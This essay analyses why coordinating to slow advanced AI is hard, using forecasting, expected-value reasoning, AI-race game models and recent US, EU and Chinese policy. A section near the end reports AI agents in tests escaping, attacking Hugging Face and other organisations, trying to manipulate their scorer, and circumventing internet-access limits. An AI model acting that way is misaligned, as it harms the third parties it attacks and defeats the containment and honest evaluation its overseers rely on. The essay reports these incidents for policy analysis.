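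AI forecasters may not solve this problem either. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. But governments need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier.

### The famine that Ehrlich predicted

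In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford entomologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, starvation killed four to five million people in that decade, mostly because of war. About one person in four was hungry when Ehrlich's book appeared. That share later fell to about one in ten, although the world's population more than doubled.

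The book added to a fear of overpopulation that had been growing since the 1940s, and the policies it encouraged did great harm. International organisations funded programmes to lower birth rates in poor countries. In Egypt, South Korea and elsewhere, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive devices they inserted into women. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity or ration cards. India sterilised an estimated 8 million people between 1975 and 1977, according to Manchester Times' *The long shadow of Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb'*, although Smithsonian magazine gives a similar figure for 1975 alone. China's one-child policy led to perhaps 100 million coerced abortions. Ehrlich did not call for this brutality, but he wanted the United States to press other governments to run vasectomy campaigns.

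Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* credits policy, technology and markets with averting famine there. Fear of famine was one reason for the policies, so Ehrlich's defenders could say that his warning helped prevent what he predicted. But he had predicted that deaths would rise even if people acted, and someone who believed him had little reason to invest in the better seeds and fertiliser that did much to avert famine.

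### The Collingridge dilemma

People had known about Ehrlich's problem for a long time. With a new technology, it is harder even to know what to worry about. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so many businesses and households depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

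One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. Planners could still have laid out suburbs then where people didn't need a car. By the time they understood the effects of traffic and smog, millions of people already lived in places where they had to drive.

Collingridge recommended relying less on prediction and preferring choices that are easy to reverse. This is good advice for most technologies, but it helps less when the harm is irreversible.

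### Acting on a 2 per cent chance

A planner can act sensibly without a confident forecast by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents on average. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units, and a precaution that costs 5 units would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 10 units, from 20 to 10, so it is worth buying even though the loss would probably not have happened without it.

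If a government faced 100 separate dangers like this and took the precaution every time, it would spend 500 and avoid one loss of 1,000 on average. In 98 cases nothing would have happened even without the precaution, and in one the loss would happen despite it. Critics could call these false alarms and a failure, but the policy would still have saved twice what it cost.

The estimate of 2 per cent doesn't have to be exact. Halving the risk saves more than 5 whenever the original risk is above 1 per cent, so a planner who cannot tell 2 per cent from 10 per cent should act in either case. A warning can therefore be useful even if it is too vague to score well in a forecasting tournament.

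A modest chance of famine in 1968 would have justified spending heavily on better crops, but not forced sterilisation. This is one reason to judge a warning together with the action proposed in response.

### When does the calculation go wrong?

The rule is only as reliable as the probability used in it. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, halving the risk is worth 100 units to the first group and 0.6 to the second. A precaution that halves the risk for 5 units is therefore well worth buying on the first estimate but not on the second.

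The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has derived such probabilities from a validated method. They think the numbers make vague intuitions look like measurements. They also argue that a democratic government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people they burden, and that it cannot do so with a guess.

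This is a strong objection to expensive policies that depend on one number, especially when the possible loss is enormous, because then almost any invented probability seems to justify almost any measure. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units is an expected loss of 1,000, and no one can tell from experience whether the true chance is one in a million or one in a trillion. But a government that does nothing is also judging the risk. In the earlier example, refusing to pay 5 makes sense only if the risk is below 1 per cent, and officials should have to defend that belief too.

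Precautions can also cause disasters. If the precaution in the example had a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, that risk would cancel the whole saving and leave only the cost. Szilard's reasonable fear of a German bomb helped to start a nuclear arms race. Such side effects are as hard to predict as the original danger, and planners may look less carefully for flaws in their own plans.

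Waiting can also bring better information. Suppose the estimate of 2 per cent is an average, and the true risk is equally likely to be 4 per cent or zero. Acting now saves 10 on average and costs 5, a gain of 5. If research will soon settle the question, a planner who waits will buy the precaution only if the risk is real. It would then save 20 and cost 5, a gain of 15. Because the risk has an even chance of being real, waiting gains 7.5 on average. But if delay would make the precaution half as effective, waiting gains only 2.5, and acting now is better.

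Rules adopted too early may also restrict the wrong thing, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did. The safety-at-sea treaty reduces this problem by including a procedure for amending its standards. Governments can sometimes act early and correct the details later, but a rule that creates powerful beneficiaries may be hard to change.

### What did AI forecasters expect in 2026?

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by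 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

The experts disagree widely. An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, so a lot of doubt would remain even if they all agreed. Most of the forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

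The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI may develop, forecasts a narrower milestone called the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group says its timelines have become slightly shorter and that it is somewhat more confident in them. An AI could reach this milestone long before it could replace a lawyer, so the two sets of forecasts may conflict less than they seem to.

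Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress in recent years. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Specialists gave 8.6 per cent. In a survey in the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR reported that a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

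Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he may be inclined to notice fast progress, but he found his own forecasts were also too slow.

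Technology does not always move faster than people expect. The forecasters of 2022 were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Faster progress in AI also does not prove that AI is more dangerous, although it does leave less time to prepare if it is.

### Can people agree on a step without agreeing on the risk?

Suppose the concerned and sceptical groups considered three measures. The costs and effects here are invented, and a catastrophe again costs 1,000 units.

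| Measure | Cost | Expected saving if the risk is 20 per cent | Expected saving if the risk is 0.12 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share reports of accidents (cuts the risk by a tenth) | 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Require safety tests (halves it) | 5 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Ban the technology (cuts it by nine-tenths) | 50 | 180 | 1.08 |

Both groups should support sharing reports, although the sceptics gain very little from it. Only the concerned group would want the tests or the ban. Parties who disagree this much can agree on measures that require little of them, but these may be too weak if the concerned group is right.

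The two groups may be able to do more with an agreement that depends on future evidence. The 22 forecasters worked together to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. Suppose both groups agree on a warning sign, such as an AI system evading its developers' control in a test. The sceptics think there is only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, but if they did, they would raise their estimate of the risk to 10 per cent. A ban would then save 90 for a cost of 50. The sceptics can therefore promise today to accept a ban if the sign appears, at an expected cost of only 0.5 (1 per cent of 50).

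Disagreement about timing can similarly make limits easier to agree on. Someone who doesn't expect AGI before 2050 loses little by accepting a limit that applies only to AGI. The superpowers likewise found it easier to give up weapons in orbit before their armed forces depended on them.

Such an agreement works only if the warning sign comes before the catastrophe and everyone can recognise it. If the trigger is vague, countries may fail to cooperate, as the students did when they did not know the threshold for disaster. A government that hopes to win a race also has a reason to claim to believe the lowest estimate, and nobody can easily check whether it does.

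## Does advanced AI repeat these obstacles or change them?

Advanced AI may offer the winner of a race a bigger prize than any earlier technology did. Some researchers expect that whoever first controls superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work, will gain a decisive military advantage. But if its developers lost control of it, they would suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else, whereas most of the damage from a country's coal burning falls on others.

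| | Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Climate change | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from moving first | Large, but rivals caught up | Little | Possibly huge and permanent |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the countries at war | Mostly other countries and later generations | Everyone, including whoever causes it |
| Actors that matter most | Two at first | Dozens of large emitters | Two countries and a few companies, for now |
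| Can others check compliance? | Tests yes, secret factories no | Mostly | Large groups of chips perhaps, their use hardly |
| Speed | Four years to the second country's bomb | Decades | Months between major models |

The number of actors could grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. But few of them have enough computing power to compete. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

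*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that overfishing and climate change become easier to manage as the damage becomes visible, while a lead in AI only becomes more valuable. AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear testing, because nuclear tests shake the ground and an AI model is a file in a data centre. Dasdan's claim in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) that verification is impossible for AI is too strong, however. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. This could help inspectors find a hidden data centre, although it would not show what the chips were computing.

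### A race for a prize, with a shared catastrophe

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, it takes a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50 on average. Any racing, by one country or both, carries the same chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which nobody gets the prize and each country loses *D*. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

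| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −*pD*, 100(1 − *p*) − *pD* |
| **A races** | 100(1 − *p*) − *pD*, −*pD* | 50(1 − *p*) − *pD*, 50(1 − *p*) − *pD* |

If B races, A is exposed to the catastrophe whether or not it races. By racing too, A gains 50(1 − *p*), so it races unless catastrophe is certain. The same is true for B, so mutual racing is stable at any *p* below 100 per cent.

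If B pauses, A gets 50 by pausing and 100(1 − *p*) − *pD* by racing. Pausing is at least as good when *p* is at least 50/(100 + *D*). This threshold is 25 per cent if *D* is 100, and 10 per cent if *D* is 400. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. Here are A's payoffs when *D* is 400:

| A's choice | B's choice | 5 per cent risk | 20 per cent risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
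| Pause | Pause | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Pause | 75 | 0 |
| Pause | Race | −20 | −80 |
| Race | Race | 27.5 | −40 |

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, derives the same threshold by comparing winning and catastrophe with a mutual pause. When *D* is 400, winning is 50 better than a mutual pause and catastrophe is 450 worse. The loss is nine times the gain, so the threshold is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the loss were 99 times the gain, the threshold would be 1 per cent. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

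At the threshold, where the risk is exactly 10 per cent, country A would still need complete trust in its rival, B. Pausing gains A nothing if B also pauses, and leaves A worse off if B races. At a risk of 15 per cent, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 63 per cent likely to do the same. At 20 per cent, the required likelihood falls to 44 per cent.

Both governments also have to believe that the risk is high. The forecasters discussed earlier put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and at 0.12 per cent. With *D* at 400, a government that accepted the first figure would be in a stag hunt, but one that accepted the second would race whatever its rival did. The worried government would expect this and race too. The sceptical government would be willing to pause only if *D* were at least about 41,600, which is more than 400 times the prize.

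### When a second racer adds to the danger

Mutual racing is always stable in this game because a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 10 per cent risk and two create a 20 per cent risk, with *D* still at 400. If B races, A gets −40 whether it races or pauses. If two racers created more than a 20 per cent risk, A would do better to pause even if B raced.

Racing can also become unstable if rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, partly because a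 firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid disaster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so their restraint requires neither concern for later generations nor a government. They do need to know how dangerous the technology is, and in the model they know this exactly.

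### Cutting corners on safety

Developers can also choose how much safety to give up in a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team also has some "enmity" towards the others, and at maximum enmity it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

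The result depends on how much skill matters. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that a team gains at most half that range by abandoning all precautions. With maximum enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

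In this model, having more teams or more information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, and the leader then has to do the same. With two fully informed teams, halving the enmity between them lowers the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

An experiment with human players gives this some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* (2026) found that people in an idealised AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move.

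Yet Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down if others do. Information about who is ahead may therefore be dangerous when there is no agreement to slow down, but such an agreement is hard to sustain if firms can't see each other's progress.

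Even good information may not be enough to stop a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If firms think this is likely enough, they race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can also backfire at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

### Would a moratorium serve a country's own interests?

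*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Pausing means stopping temporarily to work on safety, so a state that pauses can still win but is less likely to.

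The outcome depends on four things: the size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, uncertainty about the technology, and the cost of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds":

| World | What the two states do |
| --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if not |
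| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause because racing is too dangerous |

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give Preemption if the loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. They give Trust from there up to about 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony above that. More uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, because a state that sprints is less sure of winning.

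This changes when one state has a lead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the states are in Subversion when the loss from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the gain from a safe win. The leader can still hope to win without taking risks, but the laggard can't.

Safe Harmony depends on the generous assumption that a state can pause while its rival races and still win. In the evenly matched case, the pausing state has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it does. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, it would no longer reduce the danger from a racing rival, and each state would again race if its rival did.

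Roussel and colleagues accept that a moratorium is barely feasible at present, but think growing fear of AI is making it more feasible. Their evidence is mostly opinion polls, expert statements and new government institutions. For instance, 61 per cent of Americans in a 2023 poll thought AI posed risks to humanity. Such evidence does not show how a president would weigh those risks against losing to China. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

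### The case for racing

Someone can accept that AI is very dangerous and still want to race to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument for racing before criticising it. The argument is that AGI may be possible soon, and that whoever controls it first may be able to dominate everyone else. An authoritarian government could use that power to end free elections and entrench itself permanently. Other countries are racing or soon will be, so a country that holds back may end up dominated by one of them.

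Delay also has drawbacks. AI that people can control might cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so people would die while waiting for it. Safety researchers may need very capable systems to study and to help them, in which case slowing AI would also slow their research. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could be decisive. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that with the United States only six to nine months ahead of China, "every month counts".

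The earlier game understates the fear of losing to an authoritarian state, because the loser scores zero and is not conquered. Suppose losing the race is as bad as the catastrophe, at −400. The risk threshold for a stable mutual pause stays at 10 per cent, because a country that pauses with its rival does not lose. But at a 20 per cent risk, A must be 80 per cent confident that B will pause, compared with 44 per cent before. This fear therefore does not rule out an agreement, but it makes trust and verification much more important.

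Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control and misuse by the winner. A government that expects to lose may also start a war to stop its rival from finishing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage refutes the case for racing, because it also implies that a race could provoke war between great powers.

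Winning the race to AGI may also bring less advantage than the racers expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) adds that the two countries have different goals and that China is stronger in robots and other physical uses of AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race. They think the opponent's choice is far from certain, and that each country can influence what the other does. The case for racing is therefore strong when the alternative is a pause that only one country observes, but much weaker when it is a mutual pause that both can verify. Even a mutual pause would delay new medicines and might delay safety research.

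### What if the United States slowed down alone?

Even a country that slows its AI development alone may lose less of its lead than one might expect. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed its own. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, but without American advances to follow, they would be about 13 or 14 months behind.

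ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. One form is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Chinese companies also learn from published research and can buy training materials once they become cheaper. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake.

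ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first restricts what companies can use to build AI, such as computing power. The United States would lose some of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. ChinaTalk's figures rest on an estimate that 16 times the computing power is equivalent to a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. By that rule, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead.

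In the second kind, companies keep building but hold new models back for longer to test them. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese companies, an extra six-month delay would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. But this kind would not slow AI development inside American companies, where some of the danger lies.

These estimates are rough because nobody can directly measure how much of China's progress comes from drafting, and evidence about distillation is scarce. Chinese companies would also keep improving with their own chips and ideas, so the United States would lose its lead if it paused for long enough.

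A common rule could provide far more time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule. The extra 51 months are much longer than any estimate of the American lead over China. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

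Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and are not predictions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed are assumptions taken from another group's worked example. The figures also describe companies, which a government could bind by law, whereas no government can bind both the United States and China.

The United States is trying to extend its lead. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mint cites an estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI and smuggled chips another fifth. If the Chinese company Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

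A longer lead over China would give the United States more time to slow down safely, but the country may not use that time. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace AI. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against pacing. Restrictions meant to make an American slowdown safe may also look to China like an attempt to win the race, which would reduce the trust needed for a mutual pause.

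### Six doublings in two years

Negotiators may also have to regulate a technology that changes while they talk. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that the best AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. If that length doubles every four months, it would double six times during two years of negotiation, growing from one hour to 64 hours, for example.

Here is how the same pace compares with some earlier negotiations:

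| Process | Time | Growth in task length at that pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From Chernobyl to two conventions on nuclear accidents, 1986 | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| Serious talks on the Montreal Protocol, 1986–87 | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| From the Titanic sinking to a treaty, 1912–14 | 21 months | 38 times |
| From the decision to negotiate a Pandemic Agreement to its adoption, 2021–25 | 41 months | About 1,200 times |

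These multiples measure the length of tasks AI can complete, not how dangerous it is. The tasks come mostly from software work, where success is easy to score, and an AI that completes them only half the time may be too unreliable for many jobs. The measure also becomes less reliable once AI can complete even the longest test tasks. The pace may change too. If each doubling took seven months, task length would grow about 11-fold in two years instead of 64-fold.

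If progress speeds up instead, the most dangerous part may come last. Gan assumes an 18-month race in which AI takes 15 months to get halfway to its final level and three months to cover the rest. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. A government that waited until the halfway point would have three months left, less time than countries took to agree on even the Chernobyl conventions.

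### When the danger is close

Fast progress also has one advantage for coordination. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, the victims would include current voters and officeholders. The generations Gardiner describes gained nothing from restraint because only their successors benefited, whereas a president who prevents an AI catastrophe during her own term may save her own life. If the risk over those four years is 10 per cent, it is slightly higher than the 8 per cent chance of a flood in the earlier example, and she cannot leave the damage to someone else.

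But the gains from AI would come just as soon. Economic growth and better weapons could help a leader before the next election, while voters would not see a catastrophe she prevented. Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. In a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, one reader wrote that building superintelligence quickly might allow someone in power to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

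Some leaders in the AI race say they would rather slow down together. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Players in a stag hunt have the same preferences, but a leader gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does when nobody expects the others to stop.

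Near-term danger therefore weakens the part of the argument that depends on leaders neglecting later generations. Leaders can want a pause without caring about the year 2150, but they still have to take seriously a catastrophe that has never happened, while there is still time to negotiate. If they expect it in three years, they have a strong personal reason to act, but two years of talks would use up most of that time. Leaders who expect it in 25 years have plenty of time for a treaty but much less reason to start on one.

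## How far have governments and companies coordinated on AI?

Governments began discussing the dangers of AI years before any AI system had done large-scale damage. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems, could cause catastrophic harm. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, so these governments were reacting mainly to forecasts. The declaration did not oblige them to do anything.

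Companies promised more at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including one from China, said they would set limits on the risk they would accept, and would not develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits. Each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it kept to them.

The summits then moved away from safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later focused mostly on spreading the benefits of AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a panel of 40 scientists and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can make rules. In November 2025 China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses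 APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

### Binding laws and a broken pledge

The European Union has the strongest binding rules on frontier AI. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, have a dangerous model taken off the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

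The EU's AI Act works a little like the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol, because a developer that ignores it risks losing European customers. But the act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It largely does not apply if a company trains a more dangerous model in California and uses it only for its own research.

The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027, while those for AI inside products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The technical standards were not ready, and companies had complained that the rules would hold Europe back. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place.

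California passed a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, worries that companies could formally comply with such laws without changing how they operate. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

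Competition led Anthropic to weaken a safety pledge. In 2023 the company promised to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough first. In February 2026 it changed the pledge so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, because it thought that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. As in the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic had a reason to break its promise, and nobody outside the company could stop it.

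### When AI agents got out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Many of the agents left the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents also tried to manipulate the system scoring them, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, though they did little tangible damage. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

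This was a clearer warning shot than most because the agents attacked a real company without being told to, and outside investigators confirmed it. But few members of the public felt any harm, and people who wanted reassurance could still dismiss it as a fault in the test.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers are following comparable standards. Even a company that wants to be careful therefore cannot tell how far a pause will put it behind its competitors.

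Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that politics moved too slowly even before the July attack. By June he had compared political institutions, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, which he called pacing. He was convinced partly by how fast AI had advanced since about the summer, and he also cited the attack on Hugging Face.

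Amodei wanted each company to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek coordination with China. NDTV Profit notes that governments might need to relax antitrust law to allow the agreements between companies, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

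Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In this case, one company's restraint did make it easier for another to follow. But Thezvi reports that neither has fully kept the commitment. Both gave evaluators some access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

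On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. The government also has few staff to check whether companies comply. The American centre that tests AI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

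### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Only the United States and China could agree to slow most frontier development. They have been discussing AI since 2024.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks but announced no agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
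| South Korea, October 2025 | Xi suggested working together on AI, among other subjects |
| Beijing, May 2026, and Washington, September 2026 | The governments agreed to communicate better about AI risks, including through a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | They promised more cooperation but announced no new mechanism |

It was unclear how the White House responded to Xi's suggestion in 2025, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). Less than a year later, the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The July attack may have helped bring about the agreement, but the governments were already discussing AI risks in May.

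The incident channel resembles the direct link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI system escapes from a laboratory in one country and attacks computers in the other, a quick explanation could stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the channel does not limit what either country builds. Each government also has reasons not to report an incident, because a report reveals something about its technology and may embarrass it. Countries were slow to report disease outbreaks for similar reasons.

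Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. In China's official account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his term for AI.

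These positions are less opposed than they sound. Trump rejected global rules but had accepted a channel between the United States and China. Xi's enthusiasm also fits China's interests, since it is behind in AI and would gain if the United States slowed down. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs, likewise proposed that every country destroy its bombs.

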